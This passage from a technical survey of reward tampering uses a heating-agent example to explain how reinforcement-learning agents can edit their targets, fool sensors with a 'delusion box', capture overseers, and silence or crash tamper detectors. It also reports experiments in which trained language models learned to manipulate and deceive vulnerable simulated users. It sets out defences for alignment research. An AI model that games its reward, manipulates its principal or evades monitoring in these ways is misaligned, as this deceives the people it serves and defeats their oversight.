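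In Absent Supervisor, the fixed reward model contained errors, and nine of the ten runs without the filter did worse than the Oracle's worst run, while MCVL performed at the Oracle's level. The agent without the filter also cheated in Tomato Watering, but that comparison was unfair because MCVL's filter used an accurate world model that the other agent lacked. The clearest evidence for the filter itself therefore comes from one grid world, Absent Supervisor.

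Opryshko and colleagues also tried keeping the suspect transitions and replacing their rewards with a large penalty, but this worked less well than discarding them. The penalties discouraged the copies from learning to cheat, so the forecasts no longer showed where a new cheating transition would lead.

### What the filter costs

MCVL needs starting data that contain no cheating. Without such data, it did no better than the ordinary learner in Box Moving, though 300 steps of safe training were enough for every run to succeed. For the robots, random movements provided suitable data because they rarely triggered the faults. In the grid worlds, an agent exploring at random soon found the cheats, so Opryshko and colleagues built safe versions with the cheats removed. This requires knowing which cheats to remove, and a capable agent may find others.

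The extra computation made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. A HalfCheetah run, for example, took 272 minutes instead of 65.

The method has had little testing with a learned world model. The agent used one to simulate its policies only in Box Moving, where it again matched the Oracle. The other tests used the true dynamics, with special help in Tomato Watering. Unfamiliar surroundings also weakened the filter. The agent detected cheating less consistently when Absent Supervisor displayed ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change.

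### When the householder changes the target

None of the seven tasks includes a principal who changes the objective, but the heating agent shows what would probably happen. Suppose its reward model has learned only from a target of 21, and the householder now chooses 18. When the agent heats the room from 18 to 19, the model predicts a reward of 4.5, but the reward program gives −1.5, which triggers the check. The copy trained on the new transition learns to stop at 18, which scores 25.5 by the old estimates, while the other copy heats the room to 21 and scores 33. The agent therefore discards the transition and continues to heat the room to 21.

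The filter therefore rejects a legitimate change for the same reason it rejects a cheat. Like a TI-considering agent, it evaluates the agent's future behaviour by the present objective, even when the underlying learner is a form of Q-learning. It wouldn't give the agent a reason to hide the householder's phone, but the agent would fail to learn the new target. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences.

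A designer could make the target an input to the reward model and train the model on many settings, so that 18 would no longer be a surprise. But if the training data included rewards from the householder's changes, the model might learn that lowering the target to 15 in a cold room earns 36 points. The agent's own edit would then not be a surprise either. To prevent this, the agent could hold the target input at its present value while scoring both copies, and only a signed instruction from the householder could change that value. Opryshko and colleagues did not test such a version.

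### The delusion box

The bucket in Tomato Watering falsifies what the agent observes without changing its objective. MCVL prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. A lamp under the heating agent's thermometer raises the same problem. If the world model treats the thermometer reading as the room's temperature, the agent will value the lamp even when it judges every plan by a target of 21 degrees.

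Ring and Orseau represented input tampering with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors and runs a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. The program can pass observations through unchanged or replace them with any others the agent chooses.

They argued that a reward-seeking agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the agent's probability that it exists, and let r̄ be the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, because it delivers a reward of 1 whenever it exists. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

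P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than about 67% confident that the box works. If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%, so even an agent that does well honestly will use the box once it is nearly certain that the box works.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for agents that pursue a goal defined by their observations and for agents rewarded for predicting their inputs. Agents rewarded for prediction can program the box to show them something monotonous. An agent that seeks knowledge will not use the box all the time, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself, but seeking knowledge would not make it keep a room warm.

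Everitt and colleagues built a version of rocks and diamonds in which the agent sees only four nearby tiles and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile. It gets the most reward by filling all four tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Their Claim 6 states more generally that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function.

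This incentive is weaker when the agent and the reward function share a sensor, because the agent may need accurate readings to plan. A heating agent that holds a lamp under its only thermometer can no longer tell how cold the room is. If the reward function has a separate thermometer, the agent can heat that one and still get an accurate reading from its own.

### Rewarding the whole record

A *history-based* reward depends on everything the agent has done and observed. A reward program that receives only a reading of 21 degrees cannot distinguish a warm room from a lamp heating the thermometer, but one that also receives the agent's actions can withhold the reward if the agent switched the lamp on.

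According to Claim 7 of Everitt and colleagues, some history-based reward function avoids input tampering if there is a deterministic policy that reliably does the task. The proof uses a function that gives reward only while the agent's history matches that policy. In the grid world with the fake diamonds, this function would give reward only if the agent stepped up, stepped right and then stopped.

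This shows that a solution exists, but a designer who already knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful reward function would have to recognize honest success in records that the designer had not foreseen. History-based rewards also do not protect the reward function from tampering, because the original function no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with a safeguard against target tampering.

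### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the agent's world model, which Everitt and colleagues call *belief-based* reward. Under this proposal, the heating agent gets no reward from the lamp as long as its model distinguishes the room's temperature from the sensor reading. The proposal also gives an agent a reason to keep its sensors reliable, because it gets more reward when it can estimate the state of the world accurately.

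That reason does not apply in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations. A heated room is not fully predictable, because people open doors and the weather changes.

Such a reward is also difficult to specify before the agent has learned its model. The designer must write a description, such as "the temperature of the living room", and the agent must later match it to some part of the model. Hibbard accepts that the match may fail, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work.

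The world model must also be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This is more persuasive for large errors than for small ones. A heating agent could run a boiler well even if its model made one mistake, which was to conclude that the room was warm when a lamp was heating the thermometer.

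### Reading the beliefs correctly

A belief-based reward function receives the agent's internal representation of the world, so it has to interpret that representation correctly. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states. One model might store 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changed the heating agent's model from one format to the other, a fixed reward function could start rewarding a cold room, although neither the room nor the target had changed.

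A change to the world model can therefore alter what the agent pursues, just as a change to the target can. According to Claim 8, if the reward function is fixed and the world model affects the world only through the agent's actions, a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model. Such an agent might resist training that would make its model more accurate. According to Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent under the same conditions has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided it also plans as if it will learn nothing about the world from later versions of the model.

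Claim 9 removes the motive to tamper with the world model, but the agent can still exploit errors in how the reward function interprets it. A neural network represents its beliefs as a long list of unlabeled numbers. If the reward function wrongly gives some of these lists the reward meant for a warm room, the agent can earn that reward by taking actions that produce them. In one Ant run with a fixed reward model and no filter, the agent similarly exploited the reward model's errors until its predicted return was far above anything achievable, while its true performance collapsed.

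Everitt and colleagues argue that a TI-ignoring agent's beliefs are interpretable in principle, though they do not provide a method for interpreting them. Their reason is that the agent does not tamper with its model, so the relationship between the world and its beliefs stays stable. The beliefs must also contain the relevant information. If no observation ever distinguishes a warm room from a thermometer heated by a lamp, the agent has no basis for representing the difference. A second thermometer across the room would provide that basis.

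*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a method that requires less interpretation. For each state s it might bring about, the agent predicts the probability of receiving each reward signal r, written B(r | s), and the probability of each reward according to its beliefs about what the principal values, written C(r | s). The designer sets these up to agree whenever the signal is accurate, and the agent may take an action only if they agree in every state the action could lead to.

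The heating agent predicts that using the lamp would almost certainly earn it full reward, but that the householder is unlikely to value a room at 15 degrees so highly. Because these predictions disagree, the rule forbids the lamp. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent restricted in this way chooses actions by the expected value of the resulting state under its present beliefs about the principal's values, so it gains nothing by falsifying the signal. The designer only needs to be able to get probabilities from the agent, without listing the ways to tamper or finding out from the network whether the agent believes it has tampered.

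The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to construct the two predictions reliably. Predictions learned by neural networks would rarely agree exactly, so a practical version of the rule would have to tolerate small differences. A capable agent could then look for ways to tamper that keep the difference within that tolerance.

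## Letting the principal change the target without the agent steering the change

Suppose only a signed instruction from the householder can change the heating agent's target. The agent still sends a daily report, and in one it states that 15 degrees is a healthy temperature for a living room. The householder believes this and lowers the target from 21 to 15. The signature is genuine, the log shows nothing unusual, and the reward program gives the agent 36 points although the room is no warmer.

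*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* warns that an agent built to accept corrections gains a reason to manipulate people into removing restrictions that lower its score. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason, but it also can't prepare for a change it knows is coming. Researchers have proposed several ways to build an agent that responds to its principal's changes without trying to steer them.

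### Why a kind goal is not enough

In Clark's account, an agent with a settled goal, whatever that goal is, achieves more of it if people are less likely to overrule the agent, other things being equal. A goal is settled if the agent doesn't see being overruled as evidence about what its goal should be or as a correction of its mistakes. An agent that cares about people's welfare has a reason not to harm them, but it may still gain by managing the few who can overrule it.

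Suppose a heating agent's goal is the total comfort of 1,000 residents, and a committee of five of them can overrule it. Even if capturing the committee deprived those five of all their comfort, the total would fall by only 0.5%. By Clark's reasoning, the agent has reason to capture the committee if freedom from it is worth more to the agent than that loss. In a household of one, the overseer is the only person the agent serves, so the loss would be 100% and the agent would have no reason to capture the overseer.

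The comparison assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally, that capture harms only the overseers, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected. Clark derives the direction of the incentive but does not measure its strength in any real system. If the agent is uncertain about its goal, its uncertainty is well calibrated, and its overseers are reasonably rational, the incentive reverses because the agent has a reason to want their honest judgement.

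### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

An agent that learns its target from people has to find out what the target is and earn reward according to it at the same time. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied when earning reward distorts the learning. They describe a learning process, ρ, by the probability it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations, written P(R | h, ρ). The expected reward function, e_ρ(h), is the average of the reward functions weighted by these probabilities.

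A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot shift this average in advance. At any point in the history, the expected value of e_ρ(h) must be the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on:

Σ_h P(h | history so far, π, ξ) e_ρ(h) does not depend on π

where π is the policy and ξ is the agent's prior belief about which environment it is in.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only finding out a fact about its environment. There must be some rule, η, that assigns reward functions to environments, so that learning about the reward function is just learning which environment, μ, is the real one:

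P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent earns reward if white wins when it plays white, and if black wins when it plays black. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards but not the sides, so that it earns reward when it loses. Each reward function has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is easier than winning one.

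Armstrong and colleagues also built a small grid world in which an agent learns its career from its parents. It earns 10 points for collecting money if it should be a banker, or 1 point for collecting a stethoscope if it should be a doctor, and it loses 0.1 points with every step. The first parent it visits decides which career it should have. If it visits neither, it gives each career's reward half weight. The experiment treats the mother's answer as the correct one. A second agent uses the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her.

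| What the agent knows about the answers | What the first agent does | Its true reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

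The process is riggable in the first two rows, unriggable but influenceable in the third, and uninfluenceable in the fourth. In the first row, the agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids a question because it knows it won't like the answer. A heating agent with the same flaw might not read the householder's message if it expected a demand for more heat.

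A riggable process can even lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother reduced the reward by an extra point under both careers, the agent in the first row would still ask her, because it prefers being a banker with the penalty to being a doctor without it.

### Treating instructions as evidence

Under *direct learning*, the agent assumes that the principal has a true target, which the agent cannot observe, and uses instructions as evidence about that target. It never treats the number in the file as its objective. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. For the heating agent, the procedure has four steps.

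1. The designer gives the agent a prior probability for each possible true target.
2. The designer also specifies how likely the householder is to send each instruction, given the true target and the circumstances.
3. When an instruction arrives, the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. It chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over the targets it still considers possible.

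Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.8 that the true target is 21 and 0.2 that it is 15. A householder who has heard no health advice would send the instruction "15" with probability 0.9 if they wanted 15 and 0.05 if they wanted 21. After receiving that instruction, the agent assigns 15 a probability of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82.

But if the agent has just falsely told the householder that 15 degrees is healthy, the householder might send "15" with probability 0.9 whichever target they truly want. The instruction is then no evidence of what they want, and the agent's probability that they want 15 stays at only 20%. The agent is therefore still working for the same objective, even though its lie has changed the file.

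Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 4) that a direct learner's only possible instrumental goal for the principal's instructions is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The claim holds when the instructions affect the world only through the agent's actions, the true target carries no information about how the world behaves, and the reward depends on the true target and not on the instructions. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that trusts the user visits the user as soon as it can.

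The weak point is step 2. The agent never observes the true target, so it cannot learn from experience how instructions relate to that target, and the designer has to specify the relationship. Designers often assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this assumption does not hold for a person the agent has misled. If the formula left out the effect of the health advice, the agent would move to 82% just as if the instruction were sincere.

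The prior can also be wrong. If the designer allowed only targets between 18 and 24 degrees, a householder who needed 26 because of an illness could not persuade the agent, however often they repeated the instruction. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews results showing that CIRL agents may ignore instructions when their prior is inaccurate or the person is not very rational. This is a serious limitation, because a correction is most useful when the designer has made an error.

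People may also still be finding out what suits them. A householder with a new heating system might try 23 degrees, then 19, before settling on 21. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the usual assumption that the person already acts almost optimally, and study observers who infer the objective of someone whose choices improve over time. They prove guarantees for some methods and models of the learner, and prove that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

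A direct learner may not leave the principal in control even if it infers the target perfectly. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates a user's decision about whether to end the conversation, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user asked. The chatbot stops exactly when it should, but it would badly serve a user who simply wanted to be obeyed, and nothing in its objective would let that user insist on obedience.

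### Using the target the principal would have set

In *counterfactual learning*, the agent works for the target that the principal would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. This avoids having to specify how instructions relate to a hidden true target. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope during the next hour. That agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximize what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its own message is no evidence of what that person would have written.

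For the heating agent, the designer might choose the safe policy "hold the room at the present target and report only the thermometer reading". The agent learns how the householder chooses targets, predicts which target they would have chosen under the safe policy, and plans for that target. The householder would have received no health advice under the safe policy, so the agent predicts a target of 21 and heats the room.

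Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 5) that, under their three assumptions for TI-considering agents, the only instrumental goal an agent of this design can have for its actual target is to make that target more informative about the counterfactual one. The agent can estimate the counterfactual target from experience if the householder makes decisions the same way in the real and imagined cases.

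*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* describes a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serve drinks. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A human checks 1% of the guests, and the robot loses a point if the check finds a mistake. The robot gives everybody a wristband, because a likely sale is worth far more than a small chance of a penalty. The remedy is to reward it for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's identity documents. It then gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

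The feature that prevents manipulation can also make the agent ignore real instructions. Suppose the agent's heating dries out the air, and the householder asks for 18 degrees because of a sore throat. Under a safe policy that heated the room less, they would not have had a sore throat or made the request, so the agent may disregard it. The *'Indifference' methods* paper therefore recommends a different method when people need real control. For the robot, the paper bases the drinks reward only on the guests whom a human happened to check. The robot cannot influence who gets checked, and the human's verdict in those cases is used unchanged.

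### Compensating the agent for a change

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, leaves the agent's target alone and adjusts its reward. When the principal changes the target, the agent receives a payment equal to

(expected total if the target had stayed the same) − (expected total after the change)

For the original heating agent, the payments work out as follows.

| Householder's decision | Total without compensation | Compensation | Final total |
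|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 21 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Raise to 24 | 31.5 | +1.5 | 33 |
| Lower to 15 | 36 | −3 | 33 |

The agent now has no reason to praise cool rooms or to hide the phone. The program sets the compensating reward once, when the instruction arrives, so after that the agent does best by meeting the new target.

To remove the agent's incentive to avoid an instruction, the compensating reward must include any loss from receiving it. Suppose receiving an instruction lowers the agent's score by half a point because it has to interrupt its heating. If the compensation covers only what happens after the instruction arrives, the agent still scores half a point more by avoiding the message. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) identifies this flaw in a naive version for shutdown buttons, and suggests giving the agent the reward it would have expected if it had avoided the shutdown.

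An indifferent agent may also neglect the equipment that makes corrections possible. It could delete the program that receives the householder's messages to free disk space, or hand the boiler to another program that ignores instructions. Carey and Everitt explain that, until an instruction arrives, the agent in effect plans as if none will come.

Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference*, from 2016, corrects this. The agent scores each plan twice, once as if somebody had imposed the instruction from outside and once as if nobody had, then takes a weighted sum of the two scores, using weights that its actions cannot change. The agent therefore keeps the receiver working, because it has a reason to prepare for both cases, but it still has no reason to make either case more likely.

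Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the principal well informed. If the householder wrongly believes that 15 degrees is healthy, an indifferent agent gains nothing by correcting them. Carey and Everitt call a person *vigilant* if that person asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would make them worse off. Their guarantees for both kinds of indifference depend on the assumption that an indifferent agent leaves the person vigilant.

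One proposal is to make vigilance a constraint instead, along with obedience and a requirement that the person can always shut the agent down without being worse off for it. These constraints are sound, but the designer would need to know what the person values in order to check them directly. A designer who knew that could program it into the agent and would have much less need for corrections.

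### Asking about actions the agent did not take

Some agents learn from ratings, so the target they pursue depends on a person's continuing judgement. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, found a way to stop such an agent from profiting when it distorts that judgement. At each step:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and takes it.
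2. It draws a second action from the same policy, independently, and asks the principal how good that one would be.
3. It receives a rating, which the first action may have distorted.
4. It uses the rating to make the second action more or less likely in future.

Suppose the heating agent can either heat the room, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter the householder, which deserves 0 but pleases them so much that they add 5 to their next rating. If the householder rates the action the agent takes, heating gets 1 and flattery gets 5, so the agent learns to flatter. Suppose instead that the agent chooses which action to have rated independently of which action it takes, and takes each action half the time. Flattery then adds an average of 2.5 to the ratings of both actions. Heating gets an average of 3.5 and flattery gets 2.5, so the agent learns to heat.

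The rating is δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the principal's honest approval of the queried action k in state s, and c is the distortion. The agent adjusts its policy in proportion to the rating times the gradient of log π(k | s). That gradient averages to zero over the queries, and c does not depend on k, so the distortion cancels on average. Uesato and colleagues proved that the expected update is the same as it would be with honest ratings. They also proved that a version based on Q-learning, with a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, converges to the principal's honest ranking of actions.

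The proofs require the distortion to raise every rating by the same amount, which flattery might do but persuasion does not. For example, a report that 15 degrees is healthy raises the rating for leaving the boiler off and may lower the rating for heating. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. They single out actions that raise their own ratings, such as a report that convinces the householder that such reports are valuable. They suspect that the method may still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions, but they have not proved it.

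The principal must also judge the long-term effects of actions that nobody has taken. But the agent needs to consider only the next rating, so it has no reason to prepare opportunities for tampering later.

### The REALab experiments

An ordinary simulator delivers the reward through a channel that no action can affect, so researchers cannot use it to study tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulated world without such a channel. All feedback passes through physical objects in that world, usually a pair of blocks whose distance apart stores a number. An agent that pushes a block changes the number it will receive. The blocks can stand for a person's opinions, so that moving them corresponds to manipulating the person.

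In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then steps on a sensor that opens a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
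| Approval of its own actions, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of its own actions, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary learner went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. Agents that sought approval for their own actions mostly gathered apples, but took a block whenever they happened to pass one. The best decoupled agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from doing so. Much of the improvement came from using approval and looking only one step ahead, which alone reduced tampering from 78% to 26% in the Q-learning agents. Decoupling then roughly halved the remaining tampering.

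These results are averages over two training runs, and a neural network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval in place of a person. Dragging a block is also a crude stand-in for changing someone's mind, since a block cannot notice what the agent is doing or form false beliefs about apples.

Williams and Carroll (2024) ran a more realistic test with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled ordinary use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An inspector who sampled a few dozen conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong. Although the users were simulated, the experiment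 shows that a trained system can learn to get better ratings by manipulating its principal, without anyone showing it how.

### What an agent gains and risks by anticipating updates

An agent that expects its target to change can plan for the change. For example, if the householder has announced that the target temperature will drop, a direct learner would not heat the room just before the drop. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that considers several possible targets may be more careful to avoid side effects that one of them would penalize.

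The same agent has a reason to seek information. Suppose the room is at 15 degrees and the agent thinks the true target is equally likely to be 18 or 21. A direct learner measures the deficit from the true target throughout. If it knew the target was 18, it would remove a deficit of 9 for 1.5 points of effort and earn 7.5. If it knew the target was 21, it would remove a deficit of 36 for 3 points of effort and earn 33. The average is 20.25. If it has to guess, it can do little better than heat the room to 19.5, for an expected 18 points. The agent would therefore give up about 2.25 points to learn the target first.

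The agent has no preference about which answer it gets, so it has no reason to mislead anyone, but it may be a nuisance. For example, it loses almost nothing by phoning the householder at three in the morning instead of asking politely at a better time. Everitt and colleagues give the more worrying example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Claims 4 and 5 permit this because both allow the agent to improve its information.

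The other risk is that the agent dismisses a real instruction. A direct learner ignores an instruction that it judges uninformative, and a counterfactual learner ignores one that the principal would not have given under the safe policy. Sometimes the agent will be right to ignore an instruction, for example when a toddler has the phone. A TI-ignoring agent would obey the toddler, but it would also obey the householder with the sore throat.

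Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two designs. The agent learns its target by one of the uninfluenceable methods, but it is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning method. It judges every plan by the current method and plans as if that method will stay in place, so it has no reason to prevent the principal from replacing it. If the agent keeps dismissing requests for 18 degrees, the householder can install a rule that outputs the number in the file, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

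Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The combination avoids this problem only because the agent ignores such modifications when it plans. It shares a weakness with other TI-ignoring designs, which is that the agent will not protect the replacement mechanism from accidents. The principal would have to secure that mechanism separately, with signed instructions and backups, and would have to notice in time that the learning had gone wrong. Everitt and colleagues argue for the proposal but do not test it experimentally.

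### When the agent changes what the principal wants

Direct learning assumes that there is a true target to discover. But a householder who spends a winter at 18 degrees may get used to it and sincerely prefer it by spring. If the agent kept the room at 18 to save effort, it has changed its principal's preference without lying.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows him some, he will start to believe them and want more. The first showing is worth −100 points by his original standards, and each later one is worth +100 by his new standards. The total becomes positive at the third showing, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a believer.

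Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts. Five of them show the range.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| The person as they are at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person as they were at the start | The system holds them to old preferences |
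| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them to better preferences |
| Every version they could become, each of which must prefer the system to its doing nothing | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

The third resembles current-objective optimization and the fourth resembles counterfactual learning. Judging by the person's starting preferences does not even reliably prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his starting ambition urges him to become a poet, changes what he wants, and keeps him writing poetry while he is miserable.

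Shortening the system's planning horizon helps in some cases and hurts in others. A system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but a system that looks one step ahead will show people clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. None of the eight objectives both avoided undesirable influence and left the system free enough to be useful. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective does, though they point out that people help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

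*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting an agent's influence on a person's preferences instead of eliminating it. The designer sets a maximum shift for any single step, δ_max, and a total budget, B, for a longer period. A heating agent might be allowed to move the householder's preferred temperature by a tenth of a degree in a week and half a degree over a winter. To enforce these limits, someone has to estimate what the householder would have preferred without the agent's influence, and the right comparison depends on the kind of system. For a teaching system, *Constructive Alignment* suggests a comparison with a human tutor's influence, since changing a pupil's preferences is part of a tutor's job.

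## Detecting and penalizing changes to the target

A lock on the target may have a flaw, and a trained agent may only roughly follow the rule of judging plans by its present target. The principal can therefore also monitor the target and penalize the agent for changing it. Lowering the target to 15 earns the heating agent 3 points more than heating the room, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of detecting the edit must exceed 3 points.

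### Ways to notice an edit

The most direct way to detect a change is to have a monitoring program compare the target that the reward program is using with the protected copy in the target service, and raise an alarm if they differ. This works however the agent made the change, whether through a bug, a forged message or a careless clean-up of the disk. The monitoring program can miss a change that the agent reverses before the next comparison, so it should compare the targets every time the reward program calculates a reward.

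An agent can also change the code that uses the number without changing the number itself. To detect this, the monitor can store a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so the monitor can check thousands of files with little computation. A hash reveals that a file has changed but not what the change does, so a routine security update will also trigger the alarm unless the principal signs a new list of hashes with each release.

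The list of hashes must be stored where the agent can't write, because an agent that can replace both a file and its hash can make them match. Metoyer had a milder version of this problem with a set of predictions hashed before the experiments that tested them. Anyone can confirm that the published file matches the published hash, but they have to take Metoyer's word for when the hash was made.

If the agent has permission to change some of its own code, hashes can't distinguish improvements from tampering. A person or a language model has to read each edit and decide whether it is legitimate. These reviewers may recognize kinds of harmful edits that nobody thought to forbid, but they also make mistakes that matter a good deal.

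The principal can also use a separate program to recompute the reward from the temperature records and the protected target, then compare it with the reward the agent received. If the agent has lowered its target to 15 and left the boiler off, the separate program gets 0 where the reward program reported 36. The clean copy of the evaluator in RewardHackingAgents served the same purpose. But the two calculations must not share their inputs, because if both programs read a thermometer with a lamp under it, they will produce the same wrong result.

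### How large the penalty must be

Let g be the agent's gain from an edit, p the probability that the principal detects it, and F the penalty for a detected edit. The edit doesn't pay if

p × F > g

For the heating agent, g is 3. If the principal detects 84% of edits, the penalty must be more than 3/0.84, or about 3.6 points.

This calculation assumes that the agent keeps the 36 points it got from the edit, minus the penalty. The principal might instead cancel those points, which would change the answer.

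| What happens after detection | Penalty needed if p is 84% |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps the 36 points | About 3.6 |
| The agent loses the 36 points and the task ends | None |
| The agent loses the 36 points, the principal restores the target, and the agent heats the room | About 0.6 |

If detection ends the task, a caught agent loses the 33 points it could have earned by heating the room, so detecting one edit in twelve would be enough to deter it. If the agent can go back to heating the room, it loses nothing from a failed attempt, so without a penalty it would do best to attempt the edit every time.

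A delay in finding the edit weakens the penalty. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step and the principal takes 100 steps to find the edit. When the agent plans the edit, it then weighs the penalty at 37% of its full size, so the penalty has to be about 9.8 points instead of 3.6 to have the same effect.

Lowering the target by a tenth of a degree gains the agent only 0.05 points, so a flat penalty of 3.6 deters this even if the principal detects fewer than 2% of such edits. If the penalty were proportional to the size of the edit, the agent could profit from small changes that the detector tends to miss.

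A penalty deters an agent only if the agent takes it into account. A planning agent will do this if its model of the world includes the detector. An agent that learns by trial and error has to change its target some of the time during training and be penalized for it, so a principal who relies on deterrence has to let the agent tamper in a setting where tampering can do no harm.

### Where the penalty must come from

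A programmer might add a penalty to the reward program, using a line that subtracts 10 points whenever the target differs from the protected copy. An agent that lowers the target to 15 would then earn 26 points, so heating the room is the better plan. But an agent that can rewrite the reward program can delete this line and make the program return the maximum reward at every step.

Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that forges an update from its manufacturer. If the agent is an ordinary reward maximizer, it plans for the rewards the updated program will give, so a penalty that exists only in the old program doesn't affect its plans.

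The penalty must therefore come from something the edit doesn't affect. In training, the program that updates the agent's parameters can run on a separate computer and subtract the penalty after the reward program computes the reward. After training, many agents no longer learn from reward, so deducting points doesn't change their behavior. For such an agent, the principal needs a consequence that works against the objective it has already learned, such as ending the task early.

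The detector needs the same protection as the target. If the heating agent could silence the alarm, it could make the edit without being penalized, so silencing the alarm is worth up to 3 points to it. The principal should treat a missing report as an alarm, because otherwise the agent can escape the penalty by crashing the detector.

### An experiment with a price on tampering

Metoyer tested a penalty that agents could neither avoid nor edit, using small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less the longer it takes.

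The agents also received a homeostatic reward for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5, grew a little at each step, and fell when the agent satisfied it. The drive, D, was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75, and the reward for each step was the fall in D. In some runs, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero.

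An agent can press this reset as often as it likes, but it can't earn more than 0.75 from its needs. With a discount factor γ and an episode of T steps, the homeostatic rewards add up to

D_0 − (1 − γ) Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} γ^{t−1} D_t − γ^{T−1} D_T

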